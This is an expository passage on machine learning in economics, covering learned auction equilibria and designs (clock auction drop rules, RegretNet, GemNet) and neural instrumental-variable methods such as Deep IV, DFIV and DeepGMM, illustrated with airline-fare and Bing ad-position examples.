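Governments often sell radio spectrum through clock auctions. The auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, and bidders say how many they want. If demand for a type exceeds supply, its price rises and another round begins. The rules can fill more than 50 pages and often change from one sale to the next, so the effect of a new rule is hard to predict from past auctions. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) asked whether learning algorithms could predict such effects.

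They studied what happens when several bidders ask to give up licences at once. To avoid leaving licences unsold, the auctioneer can't let demand fall below supply, so it has to refuse some requests. Their example has one full licence and four partial licences, each with 60% of the bandwidth of a full one. Two bidders each hold bids on three partial licences. Partial licences have become more expensive per unit of bandwidth, so both bidders may want to give up two of them and bid on the full licence instead. Demand for partial licences is six and supply is four, so the auctioneer can grant only two of the four requests.

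| Rule | How the auctioneer handles the requests | Result if both try to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Drop by bidder | Picks a bidder at random and grants all of that bidder's requests first | One bidder switches and the other keeps three partial licences |
| Drop by licence | Grants individual requests in random order | Two times in three, each bidder loses one partial licence and neither gets the full one |

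The second result follows from an activity rule, which stops bidders from increasing their total demand. Giving up one partial licence frees only 60% of the bandwidth needed to bid on a full one.

#### Making the game small enough

A complete model of a real auction would be far too large to solve, so d'Eon and colleagues started their game midway through an auction and limited it to two bidders and two types of licence. They drew the bidders' values from a model based on a 2014 Canadian auction. Each bidder had between one and seven possible sets of values.

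Some simplifications changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to study. When bidders knew each other's values, auctions often ended in a single round. When the researchers limited the number of rounds and heavily penalised everyone who reached the limit, weak bidders learned to threaten to keep bidding until then unless stronger ones gave up a licence. The researchers instead kept auctions short by banning any bid that was certain to be worse than dropping out.

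During training, they also added a small penalty for unprofitable bids to break ties between actions that would otherwise earn the same. For one of the two algorithms, they made opponents act at random 1% of the time so that bidders didn't come to rely on perfect coordination with each other.

#### Which algorithms worked

The first algorithm, Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation, uses a table rather than a neural network. For every situation a bidder can face, the table keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the ones the bidder took. Actions with higher totals become more likely. The second algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a neural network on the actions it actually tries and limits how quickly the network's behaviour can change.

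PPO needed a lot of tuning. Many of the 60 random combinations of settings often produced strategies that bidders could easily improve on. Eight of the ten best combinations used an equivariant network, which applies the same calculation to every bundle of licences, much as GameNet treats every action alike.

To check the results, d'Eon and colleagues rounded each strategy to its most likely action in every situation, so they could calculate each bidder's best deviation exactly. They then added up how much each bidder could gain by deviating, a total known as NashConv. In the two-bidder games, 904 of 1,000 runs had a NashConv of zero, which means those runs found exact equilibria of the simplified game. They discarded only 24 runs for being too far from equilibrium.

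Adding a third bidder and a fifth partial licence made the problem much harder. The table-based algorithm still did well in every run the researchers could check, but the exact check finished within an hour for only 46 of 100 runs. PPO mostly failed, with a NashConv above 3 in almost all of the 37 runs they could check and above 10 in most. The neural network was meant to cope better with large games, but its settings would probably have needed retuning for this one. Without an exact check, an analyst might have missed the failure.

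#### The effect of the rule

With two bidders, each with at least three possible sets of values, the drop-by-licence rule could lead to longer auctions, more revenue for the seller and a less efficient allocation. The bidders avoided trying to switch at the same time because they risked losing a partial licence and getting nothing in return, so prices had longer to rise.

D'Eon and colleagues got the opposite result in a simpler simulation, which assumed that everyone bids for whatever is most profitable at current prices. The drop-by-bidder rule then brought in more revenue, because the alternative often left a licence unsold. This difference in results is a good argument for modelling how bidders adapt to a rule.

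But the equilibrium result also reversed when they added a third bidder. In those games the drop-by-bidder rule led to longer auctions, higher revenue and better allocations, although more than half of the runs behind this finding were unchecked. The study shows that the rule matters and that its effect depends on the number of bidders, so a regulator could not use these results to choose a rule for a sale with dozens of bidders.

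### Letting a network choose the rules

All of these methods take the rules as given. An auction designer faces the reverse problem of finding the rules that bring in the most revenue. Roger Myerson solved it in 1981 for a single item and bidders with independent values, but theorists still have no general solution even for two bidders and two items.

Designers usually look for strategy-proof auctions, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their value, whatever the others do. Bidders can then tell the truth, so there is no need to compute an equilibrium. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, which learns approximately strategy-proof auctions. One network takes the bids and gives each bidder a probability of getting each item. Another sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of what they say the items are worth, so truthful bidders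 never pay more than their expected value.

For each bidder i, the regret is the average amount they could gain by misreporting:

regretᵢ = E[max over v′ of uᵢ(v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)].

uᵢ is the bidder's profit given their true value vᵢ, v′ is any report they could make, and v₋ᵢ is the other bidders' values. In a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, a bidder who reports their true value pays all of it if they win, so they earn nothing. If they knew the rival's report, they could bid just above it whenever their own value was higher and earn the difference, so their regret averages 1/6. In a second-price auction, the regret is zero.

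Training minimises

−revenue + Σ λᵢ·regretᵢ + (ρ/2)·(Σ regretᵢ)².

The weights λᵢ grow as long as any regret remains, so the network mostly learns to raise revenue at first and later has to remove opportunities for misreporting. Before each update, a separate 25-step search looks for profitable misreports, and the network then changes to make them less profitable.

RegretNet came close to nearly every optimal auction that theorists had found for several items, and it could handle five bidders and ten items. For two bidders and three items, it took about nine hours. An older method based on linear programming took 69 hours and had much higher regret because it allowed only five possible values per item.

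With one bidder and two items whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.554, while the best possible strategy-proof auction earns 0.550. The extra revenue is possible because the learned auction isn't quite strategy-proof. Its regret was below 0.001, but its revenue was calculated as if bidders still told the truth. As with a learned equilibrium, a tiny incentive to deviate can accompany a larger error in revenue. The true regret may also be higher than reported, because the search for misreports can miss the most profitable one.

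### Ruling out misreports by construction

Later designs restrict the network so that every auction it can represent is strategy-proof. One approach uses affine maximiser auctions, which generalise the VCG auction. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest weighted sum of reported values plus a bonus that depends on the allocation. Payments apply the VCG principle to this total. Truthful reporting is optimal whatever the weights and bonuses are, so *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions (2022)* could learn them freely, along with the list of possible allocations. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment (2026)* changes the payment rule to earn more when bidders' values are correlated, while keeping the auction strategy-proof. But many strategy-proof auctions don't have the affine maximiser form, including some that earn more.

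A more general approach is to offer each bidder a menu of bundles with prices and give them whichever option is best for them according to their report. Bidders have no reason to lie if their own report can't affect their menu, and every strategy-proof auction is equivalent to some set of such menus. The approach scales well with one bidder, where *BundleFlow (2025)* handles up to 150 items, but when there are several bidders, two of them may choose the same item.

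*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solves this problem for auctions with several bidders. During training, a penalty discourages menus that lead to conflicting choices. After training, an optimisation program raises prices wherever conflicts remain, until each bidder prefers an option that is still available. The program checks a grid of values and leaves a safety margin. This margin also rules out conflicts between grid points, because the network's output can change only by a limited amount between them.

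The table compares average revenue when values are uniform between 0 and 1 and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values.

| Auction | Exactly strategy-proof | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Yes | 1.667 | 1.499 |
| Separate optimal auction for each item | Yes | 2.083 | 1.592 |
| Learned affine maximiser | Yes | 2.277 | 1.632 |
| GemNet | Yes | 2.310 | 1.675 |
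| RegretNet or a later variant | No | 2.437 | 1.681 |

GemNet earned the most revenue among the exact designs. RegretNet's figure is higher, which could mean that GemNet misses some revenue, or that RegretNet's figure is too high because some of its bidders would misreport their values. Nobody knows the optimal revenue in these settings, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

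A third approach is to train an unrestricted network and then prove that it has the required property. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, did this for strategy-proofness in auctions of a single item to bidders with correlated values. Such an auction is strategy-proof if a winner who raises their bid still wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Myerson's method gives the item to the bidder who is expected to contribute the most revenue. When values are correlated, a winner who raises their bid can lose under this method, because the higher bid also changes how much revenue the seller expects from the other bidders.

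Guo and colleagues trained very small networks to imitate Myerson's method. Small networks tend to smooth over the fine details where violations of strategy-proofness occur, and an optimisation program can check these networks exactly for every possible bid. If it finds a violation, the researchers train the network further on that example or raise the winner's price until the violation disappears. In one set of tests, the resulting auctions earned on average 0.26% less than an upper limit that may be impossible for any strategy-proof auction to reach. A version of RegretNet that they had made exactly strategy-proof fell short by 2.7%. The exact check works only for small networks, so it is hard to extend to sales of many different items.

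Most real auctions, including clock auctions, are not strategy-proof, so their designers have to predict how bidders will respond. In 2021 Parkes suggested combining networks that design rules with networks that find equilibria. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* does so for normal-form games. One network takes a description of a problem, such as how to reward members of a team, and produces a payoff table. A second, pre-trained network predicts the table's equilibrium. Backpropagating through the second network gives an estimate of how changing the payoffs would change the players' behaviour, which is used to adjust the first network.

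A single design network can handle games with two to sixteen actions per player. To get one prediction for each game, the method selects the most random correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. The players in these games have no private information, so the method can't yet design an auction in which bidders know only their own values.

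## Deep IV: estimating the effect of a change with an instrument

To compute the equilibria of an auction, an analyst has to know the rules and what the bidders want. An airline considering a fare increase rarely knows its customers' preferences in that detail, but it has records of past fares and sales. Deep IV uses such records to estimate how sales would respond to a change in fares. It combines neural networks with an instrument, a tool economists have had since P. G. Wright introduced it in 1928.

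The airline is the main example in the 2017 paper by Hartford and colleagues. The airline raises fares as planes fill up around holidays, so its records show high fares alongside high sales, as in the earlier hotel example. It can correct for holidays by including the date in its model. Conferences also raise both demand and fares, but the airline doesn't know when they take place, so methods that assume every confounder has been measured can't correct for them.

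Setting fares at random would solve the problem, but it would have serious drawbacks. The airline would sometimes price passengers out of nearly empty flights and offer steep discounts on nearly full ones. Customers might think random fares unfair, or log in from another computer to get a lower one.

Fuel costs can be used to avoid this problem. They affect fares but don't depend on conferences, and passengers see only the fare. Fare changes caused by fuel costs are therefore as good as random.

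### How a perfect prediction can mislead

A small numerical example shows what can go wrong. Let p be the fare, z the cost of fuel and v the part of the fare that comes from conferences, all measured as differences from their averages. Suppose that

sales = −2p + e, p = z + v, e = 5v,

where z and v are independent and have a variance of 1. Conferences add e to sales. Raising the fare by one unit, with everything else unchanged, loses two sales.

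An analyst who regresses sales on fares gets a slope of

Cov(p, sales) / Var(p) = (−2·2 + 5) / 2 = +0.5,

so higher fares appear to increase sales. Adding fuel costs as a second predictor makes this worse. Because v = p − z, sales are equal to −2p + 5(p − z), or 3p − 5z. A regression on both variables now predicts every sale exactly, on held-out data as well as on the training data, and it implies that each unit on the fare adds three sales. The predictions stay perfect for as long as the airline sets fares in its usual way. If it raises the fare by one unit for some other reason, sales fall by two.

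The first stage of two-stage least squares, the standard method for instruments, regresses fares on fuel costs to get a predicted fare, which here is simply z. The second stage regresses sales on the predicted fare. Sales are −2z + 3v, and v is unrelated to z, so the slope is −2, the true effect. The method works because the predicted fare includes only the fare changes caused by fuel costs.

Two-stage least squares normally assumes that both relationships are linear and that a fare increase has the same effect on every customer. Economists had developed more flexible versions. Some build the unknown function from a fixed list of curves, and others use kernels, which compare each data point with the others. But according to Hartford and colleagues, the first kind requires the researcher to know a lot about the problem already, and both become impractical with many inputs or a lot of data.

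### Three conditions and one equation

Deep IV keeps the instrument and drops the straight lines. It assumes that the outcome is

y = g(p, x) + e,

where p is the treatment, x stands for the observed features, such as the date, and e is the combined effect of everything unobserved. The function g can have any continuous shape. An instrument z has to meet three conditions.

| Condition | In the airline example | How it could fail |
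|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fuel costs change the distribution of fares | The airline bought its fuel years ahead at a fixed price |
| Exclusion | Fuel costs affect sales only through fares | Expensive petrol makes people fly instead of drive |
| Unconfoundedness | For a given date, fuel costs are unrelated to hidden demand | An economic boom raises both fuel costs and business travel |

Averaging both sides of the formula over all cases with the same features and the same value of the instrument then gives

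E[y | x, z] = ∫ h(p, x) dF(p | x, z).

The left side is the average outcome, and F is the distribution of the treatment. An analyst can estimate both from the records. The unknown is the structural function h(p, x) = g(p, x) + E[e | x], which gives average sales if the airline set the fare to p independently of hidden demand. The second term is the average hidden demand for given features. It doesn't depend on the fare, so it cancels out when comparing two fares with the same features.

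With only two possible fares, the integral is a weighted average and the equation is easy to solve. Suppose the airline's records show the following.

| | Flights at $100 | Flights at $200 | Average seats sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fuel | 80% | 20% | 90 |
| Expensive fuel | 30% | 70% | 65 |

If a $100 fare would sell *a* seats on average and a $200 fare would sell *b*, then 0.8a + 0.2b = 90 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 65, so a = 100 and b = 50. This calculation doesn't use the average sales of the $200 flights, which conferences may have inflated.

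If the mix of fares were the same in both rows, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and could not determine *a* and *b*. This is why the instrument has to be relevant. But relevance is not always enough, because with a third possible fare, two levels of fuel cost would give two equations for three unknowns. In their 2016 draft, Hartford and colleagues explain that the instrument has to create enough variation in the treatment for the equation to have only one solution.

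*General Control Functions for Causal Effect Estimation from Instrumental Variables* (Puli and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example where the equation does not determine the effect. The treatment t is the instrument multiplied by an independent random factor with an average of zero, so the instrument changes how widely the treatment varies but not its average. The true effect is t². But t² + at also satisfies the equation for any number a, because the extra term averages zero at every value of the instrument, so no amount of data would show which function is right.

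### Two networks

Deep IV trains one network for each unknown in the equation. The first network, called the treatment network, takes the features and the instrument and outputs a distribution of the treatment. If the treatment has a few possible values, such as three ad positions, the network gives a probability for each. For a continuous treatment such as a fare, it gives a mixture of bell curves, whose centres, widths and weights the network sets. Training maximises the probability that the network gives to the treatments in the data, which is a standard prediction task.

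Two-stage least squares needs only the average fare for each level of fuel cost because it assumes a straight-line relationship between fares and sales. If the relationship is curved, average sales also depend on how fares vary around their average. Suppose an airline would sell 100 seats at $100, 50 at $200 and 40 at $300. If the fare is $100 half of the time and $300 the other half, average sales are 70 seats, but the airline would sell only 50 at the average fare of $200.

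The second network, the outcome network, is the estimate of h. Its training minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − ∫ h_θ(p, xᵢ) dF̂(p | xᵢ, zᵢ))²,

where θ stands for the network's weights and F̂ is the distribution from the first stage. In an ordinary prediction task, the network would predict the sales of a flight from the fare passengers actually paid. Here it predicts sales for many fares that the airline might have charged, given the date and the cost of fuel, and the loss compares the average of these predictions with actual sales. The fare that the airline did charge doesn't enter the second stage at all, which keeps out the influence of conferences on it.

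### Why the gradient needs two samples

For a continuous treatment, a computer can't usually calculate the integral exactly, so it draws fares at random from F̂ and averages the predictions. This introduces a subtle error into training. For one flight, the gradient of the loss is

−2 · (y − average of h) · (average of h′),

where h′ is the rate at which the network's prediction changes with a weight. If the same random fare supplies both averages, the result is the average of a product instead of the product of two averages, and these are generally different.

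In the numerical example, if h(p) = bp, training has only one weight to find, b, and h′, the derivative with respect to b, is p. When fuel costs are one unit above average, random fares have mean 1 and variance 1. The product of two independent fares then averages 1, but the square of one fare averages 2. Training with two independent fares per step therefore settles at the true effect, b = −2, while training with one shared fare settles at b = −1, half the true effect.

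Sharing a larger set of draws reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With ten shared draws, the example gives −1.82. EconML, Microsoft's software library for estimating causal effects, shares one set of draws by default in its version of Deep IV, and users can ask for separate ones.

Independent draws give a gradient that is right on average but noisy. Hartford and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler loss, which squares the error in each predicted sales figure before averaging. This loss is an upper bound on the exact one and needs only one draw per step. It works like a common technique in image recognition, where a network trains on shifted copies of a picture with the same label and learns to ignore the shift. Here the network trains on the same sales figure paired with many different fares, and learns to ignore changes in the fare that the features and the instrument don't explain.

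But such changes in the fare would affect sales too, so the network learns to underestimate the effect. EconML's *Deep Instrumental Variables* shows that the upper bound is the exact loss plus the variance of the predictions across the random fares, so it penalises any function that responds strongly to the treatment. The table compares the losses on the numerical example.

| Slope b | Ordinary prediction error | Exact Deep IV loss | Upper bound |
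|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 12.5 | 15.25 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| −1 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| −2 (true effect) | 25 | 9 | 13 |

The true effect has the lowest exact loss and the highest prediction error. Under the upper bound, the best slope is −1, and the true effect does no better than a slope of zero. More data would not help, because the penalty doesn't shrink as the data set grows. A stronger instrument would bring the slope closer to the true effect. If the variance of fuel costs were 9 instead of 1, the best slope under the upper bound would be −1.8.

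### Tuning on held-out data

Neural networks have many settings that training doesn't determine, such as the number of layers or the strength of the penalty on large weights. Analysts normally choose the settings with the lowest error on held-out data. Many researchers believed that held-out data couldn't be used this way for causal effects, because nobody observes what sales would have been at a different fare. Choosing by ordinary prediction error would indeed favour the slope of +0.5.

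Deep IV avoids the problem because both of its losses depend only on observable data. The analyst first chooses the treatment network that gives held-out fares the highest probability, then the outcome network with the lowest second-stage loss on held-out flights. Tuning the stages one after the other saves time, but the treatment network that predicts fares best may not lead to the best estimate of h.

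The first check matters most if the instrument is weak. A flexible treatment network could overfit by putting nearly all the probability on the fare the airline actually charged. The second-stage loss would then become ordinary prediction error, and the estimate in the example would return to +0.5. Testing the network on held-out fares reveals this overfitting.

If fuel costs have no effect on fares, the best treatment network ignores them. Hartford and colleagues argue that the outcome network then predicts no effect, as it should without any evidence of one. But any function with the right average would give the same value of the exact loss, and only the upper bound or some other penalty favours a flat one. Either way, an analyst could mistake an uninformative instrument for evidence that fares don't matter.

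The held-out losses can rank two models but don't show how far either is from the truth. In the example, the exact loss is (b + 2)² + 9. An analyst who doesn't know that the lowest possible loss is 9 can't tell whether a loss of 10 is good.

### Simulated airlines

To measure the error directly, Hartford and colleagues simulated an airline with a known structural function. The time of year t runs from 0 to 10, and there are seven types of customer, numbered s = 1 to 7. Sales and fares depend on a curve ψ, which changes over the year:

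p = 25 + (z + 3)·ψ + v

y = 100 + (10 + p)·s·ψ − 2p + e.

The correlation between e and v, called ρ, sets the strength of the hidden confounding. Raising the fare by one unit changes sales by sψ − 2. This is a loss of 3 sales for type 1 at t = 5 but about 25 for type 7 at t = 3, so a method that assumes the same effect for everyone must do badly. The simulation is unrealistic in other ways, since sales are mostly negative and higher fuel costs usually lower the fare.

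The researchers trained each method on 1,000 to 20,000 observations at five levels of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9, repeating each combination 40 times. They then compared its estimates with the true function on a fixed grid of fares.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deep IV | Lowest error throughout, and it fell as the data grew |
| Kernel method with an instrument | Between Deep IV and two-stage least squares at 1,000 observations, too slow for more |
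| Two-stage least squares | Did not improve with more data |
| The same with polynomial terms | Somewhat better on larger data sets |
| Ordinary neural network | Far worse than all the others |

The ordinary network still did far worse than two-stage least squares when there was little confounding. Hartford and colleagues attribute this to the test fares, which did not follow the seasonal pattern of the training fares. The network's poor score therefore reflects more than the harm done by confounding. Their explanation seems incomplete, though, because Deep IV performed well on the same test fares.

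A second simulation replaced the customer's type with a picture of a handwritten digit, so the networks had the harder task of learning from pixels how each kind of customer responds to fares. The researchers also trained the same type of network on a simulated experiment in which the airline set fares at random. With 20,000 observations, the average squared error was 0.20 for the experiment and 0.32 for Deep IV, whose error was closer to the experiment's than to an ordinary network's. But the ordinary network was a weak baseline because it also received fuel costs as an input. In the earlier example, an extra input of this kind made the predictions perfect but the estimated effect worse.

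The picture task also tested the tuning method. The researchers trained networks with many combinations of settings and plotted each network's held-out loss against its true error. The two were closely related, and the network with the lowest held-out loss was among the five with the lowest true error.

Finally, they compared the two ways of training the outcome network on the same task.

| Loss | Random fares per step | Average error | Standard deviation |
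|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 1 | 0.32 | 0.085 |
| Exact | 2 | 0.48 | 0.107 |
| Exact | 4 | 0.50 | 0.158 |
| Exact | 8 | 0.44 | 0.100 |
| Exact | 16 | 0.39 | 0.098 |

The upper bound did significantly better than every exact version except the one with 16 draws. In the 2016 draft, Hartford and colleagues argued that the exact version with one pair of draws per observation, which needs the least computation, is the most efficient when data are plentiful and computing time is scarce. The 20,000 observations here may have been too few for that argument to apply.

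The upper bound may not work as well on other problems. For most of the simulated year, fuel costs account for more than 80% of the variation in fares at a given date, so the variance penalty shrinks the estimated effect only slightly. Many real instruments are much weaker, and with them the upper bound would shrink the estimate more.

The version of the simulation without pictures has since become a standard test for methods of this kind, according to *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025). One later method tested on it, from *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020), doesn't need to estimate the distribution of the treatment. In the simulation, fuel costs meet all three conditions by design and the hidden error is additive. A low error on this test therefore shows that a method estimates well when its assumptions are true, but not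 how often they are true.

### Ad positions on Bing

Hartford and colleagues also applied Deep IV to more than 20 million observations from Microsoft's search engine Bing. They wanted to know how an ad's position on the results page affects the chance that a user clicks on it. People who search for "Coke" are likely to click on Coca-Cola's ad, which is also likely to be at the top. The user's intention therefore confounds the comparison between positions.

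The instruments came from experiments that Bing had run for other purposes, in which different algorithms scored the advertisers and so changed the order of the ads at random. Goldman and Rao (2015), in *Experiments as Instruments*, had already used such experiments to answer the same question, but they had constructed the instruments carefully and sorted pairs of advertisers and searches into categories by hand. Hartford and colleagues instead gave their networks the text of the search, the web address and the number of the experiment.

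An ordinary regression implied that moving an ad from first to second position reduces its click rate by 70% on average, while Deep IV estimated a reduction of 12%. *Counterfactuals via Deep IV*, a set of slides by Taddy, Lewis and colleagues, reports that in an earlier version of the data, users clicked on 33% of ads in first position and 10% of those in second. If an ad with a 33% click rate moved down one place, a 70% fall would reduce the rate to 10%, and a 12% fall would reduce it to 29%. An advertiser who relied on the regression would pay far too much for the top position.

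The effect also differed between ads. When people searched for a brand, position mattered more for that brand if its website was less popular. When people typed a web address into the search box by mistake, position mattered much less for the owner of that address than for its competitors. These results agree with the broad findings of Goldman and Rao, who concluded that the effect of position varies by up to 100% between types of ad. This variation undermines a standard argument for the efficiency of second-price advertising auctions, which depends on the assumption that a better position multiplies every ad's click rate by the same factor.

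Nobody knows the true effects, so agreement with the earlier study is the main evidence that Deep IV estimated them correctly. This agreement is good evidence that the networks can replace a lot of manual work, but weaker evidence for the 12% itself, because both studies used Bing's experiments as instruments and would share any flaw in them. Random assignment makes the experiments independent of what users want, but it doesn't guarantee exclusion. An algorithm that scores advertisers differently can also change which competitors appear on the page, which could affect an ad's clicks even if its own position stays the same.

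### What the data can and cannot check

An analyst can check relevance by testing whether the instrument improves predictions of the treatment on held-out data. Exclusion is different. Suppose fuel costs in the numerical example also raise sales directly, by one unit for each unit of cost, because driving becomes more expensive:

sales = −2p + z + 5v.

Since z = p − v, this is the same as −p + 4v. The records would therefore be the same as if fuel costs had no direct effect, the effect of fares were −1 and conferences added 4v to sales. Deep IV would estimate −1. Its lowest possible loss would still be 9, so the held-out data would not reveal the error. With a weak instrument, even a small direct effect can bias the estimate badly. If only a tenth of a change in fuel costs reached the fare, a direct effect of 0.2 would move the estimate from −2 to zero.

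Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proved that if the treatment is continuous, like a fare, and the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the relationships, then a valid instrument could have produced any possible data. Even infinite data could not show that an instrument is invalid. If the analyst assumes that the relationships are continuous, some invalid instruments become detectable in theory. Deep IV assumes that g is continuous, but as the driving example shows, an instrument can still fail without any sign in the data.

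Researchers therefore have to defend exclusion by argument, and the argument can be wrong even when it sounds plausible. For instance, many social scientists have used the weather as an instrument, but if rain affects many things, it can affect the outcome through any of them. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviews 289 studies and lists 194 potential violations of exclusion. A more flexible network can't fix such a study, because the problem lies in the instrument.

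Deep IV also assumes that the hidden error is additive. In the airline example, this means a conference adds the same number of sales at every fare. But people whose employers pay for the ticket probably care less about the price. Puli and Ranganath give an example in which the assumption fails. The treatment t is the sum of the instrument and a hidden factor u, and the outcome is t + t²u. The hidden factor averages zero, so the true average effect of setting the treatment to t is t. The instrument equation gives 3t, even though the instrument meets the other conditions.

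The 2017 paper also gives no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell whether the 12% could just as well have been 5% or 20%. The 2016 draft proposed two ways to measure uncertainty. One freezes the trained networks, treats the units in the last layer of the outcome network as a set of known curves, and runs two-stage least squares on data the networks have not seen. Its standard errors ignore the possibility that different training data would have produced different curves. The other method switches off units at random and measures how much the predictions vary. But the width of the intervals depends on the share of units switched off, and the researchers warned against relying on them too much. They saw no strong reason to prefer either method, and the published paper left the question for future work.

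EconML can now calculate intervals for Deep IV by bootstrapping, or retraining the networks on many random resamples of the data. But Luo, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *BGM-IV* that methods for nonlinear problems with instruments often still provide only a single estimate. A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation between samples. In the example where fuel costs affect sales directly, a large enough data set would produce a very narrow interval around −1 that excludes the true effect of −2.

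## Instrument methods after Deep IV

Deep IV and its successors have to infer sales at each fare from average sales at each level of fuel cost. This is harder than ordinary prediction because very different functions relating fares to sales can produce almost the same averages.

### Why small errors grow

In the earlier numerical example, the fare was p = z + v, where z is the fuel cost and v comes from conferences. Suppose that both z and v follow bell curves, and that sales now include an extra wave, sin(kp), which oscillates faster when k is larger. Flights with the same fuel cost have different fares, so some are at the top of the wave and others at the bottom. Averaging sales over these flights mostly cancels the wave, leaving only e^(−k²/2)·sin(kz).

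| k | Share of the wave left in the averages | Growth of an error when working backwards | Flights needed to detect a wave of height 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1.6 times | Under 100 |
| 2 | 14% | 7 times | About 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 90 times | About 150,000 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 3,000 times | About 170 million |
| 5 | 0.0004% | 270,000 times | Over a trillion |

The last column gives the rough number of flights needed by an analyst who knows everything about sales except the wave's height and wants a standard error no larger than that height. With k = 5, no airline has enough flights to tell −2p from −2p + sin(5p). Small errors in the estimated averages can also become large errors in the estimated function. If the error in the averages is 0.001·sin(4z), the function that matches them exactly contains an error of 3·sin(4p).

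Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. Graham and Rotnitzky (2026), in *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, explain that the equation may have several solutions, and that even a unique solution may change abruptly when the data change slightly. This is typical when the treatment and the instrument are continuous. According to *On rate optimal local estimation in nonparametric instrumental regression* (2009), even fairly large samples may not help much.

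The usual remedy is regularisation, which *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Misspecification* (2019) describes as replacing the unstable inverse with a stable approximation. In the example, this means damping the fast waves that averaging nearly removes. The estimate then also loses real sharp features. If many employers reimburse fares only up to $300, sales drop suddenly above $300, but a regularised estimate may show a gentle slope.

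The problem affects only the fare. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression with Observed Covariates* (2025) points out that the averaging does not smooth over the observed features. The analyst averages over fares separately for each date, so a sudden change in sales from one date to the next remains visible.

### Predicting features instead of distributions

Deep IV estimates the whole distribution of the treatment, which is difficult if the treatment is an image or has many parts. The method in *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression*, called DFIV, avoids this by writing the structural function as a weighted sum of features of the treatment:

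h(p) = u₁·ψ₁(p) + u₂·ψ₂(p) + …

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the first stage only has to predict the average of each feature. If the features are p and p², their averages at fuel cost z are z and z² + 1. Regressing sales on these two averages gives weights of −2 and 0, which match the true function.

Older methods use a fixed list of features. DFIV learns the features with two networks, one for the treatment (the fare) and one for the instrument, and alternates between two stages. In the first, it holds the fare features fixed and trains the instrument network to predict them. In the second, it holds the instrument network fixed and adjusts the fare features and their weights to fit sales. Each stage ends in a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which can be solved exactly.

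Training has to alternate between the two stages because each change to the fare features changes what the first stage must predict. *Optimality and Adaptivity of Deep Neural Features for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) notes that the best fare features may not exist, because the first-stage result can jump as the features change. DFIV's designers also tried training both networks together to fit sales, but this failed, probably because the instrument network could then learn to predict sales directly and ignore fares.

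One test of DFIV used a 4,096-pixel picture of a heart as the treatment. The heart's vertical position was the hidden confounder, and its size, rotation and horizontal position were the instruments. DFIV had the lowest error, while Deep IV gave no meaningful predictions.

However, training took a lot of computation and needed large batches of data. Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, reduced both by not differentiating through the exact solution and by penalising large changes in the final-layer weights from one batch to the next.

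### A second network that searches for errors

If h is the true structural function, the residual y − h(p) is what hidden demand adds to sales, and it is unrelated to the instrument, fuel costs. Its average product with any function f of fuel costs is therefore zero. Economists call each of these requirements a moment condition. In the generalised method of moments, the analyst picks a few functions f and finds the h that comes closest to meeting all their moment conditions.

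Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel (2019), in *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis*, let a second network, the critic, choose f. Their method, DeepGMM, trains the critic to maximise

(1/n)·Σ f(zᵢ)·(yᵢ − h(pᵢ)) − (1/4n)·Σ f(zᵢ)²·(yᵢ − h̃(pᵢ))²,

and the prediction network to minimise it. The first term measures how badly h violates the condition for f. The second stops the critic from raising its score just by making f larger, and gives less weight to noisy observations. The function h̃ is a recent copy of h that training treats as fixed.

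In the numerical example, if h(p) = bp, the residual is −(2 + b)z + (3 − b)v. If the critic can use only multiples of z, its best score is 0.25 against the misleading slope of +0.5, 0.05 against a slope of −1, and zero against the true slope of −2.

A critic that is too flexible could memorise every flight's residual. The prediction network would then do best by minimising ordinary prediction error, which brings back the confounding. Bennett and colleagues prove that DeepGMM finds the true function as the data grow if the critic is flexible enough to rule out every other function but still limited in complexity. The proof also requires training to come close to an equilibrium of the game between the networks, which is not guaranteed. Even an equilibrium doesn't remove the ill-posedness. The wave sin(5p) leaves a pattern of height 0.000004 in the average residuals, which is too small for any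 critic to find in realistic data.

Bennett and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 simulated observations, with four different structural functions.

| Average squared error | Sine | Step | Absolute value | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Two-stage least squares with polynomials | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Deep IV | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
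| DeepGMM | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Deep IV never beat the polynomial methods, even though its treatment model had the correct form in this simulation. DeepGMM did badly when DFIV's designers tested it on the airline benchmark. They suspected that this was because it treats observed features, such as the date, as part of both the treatment and the instrument.

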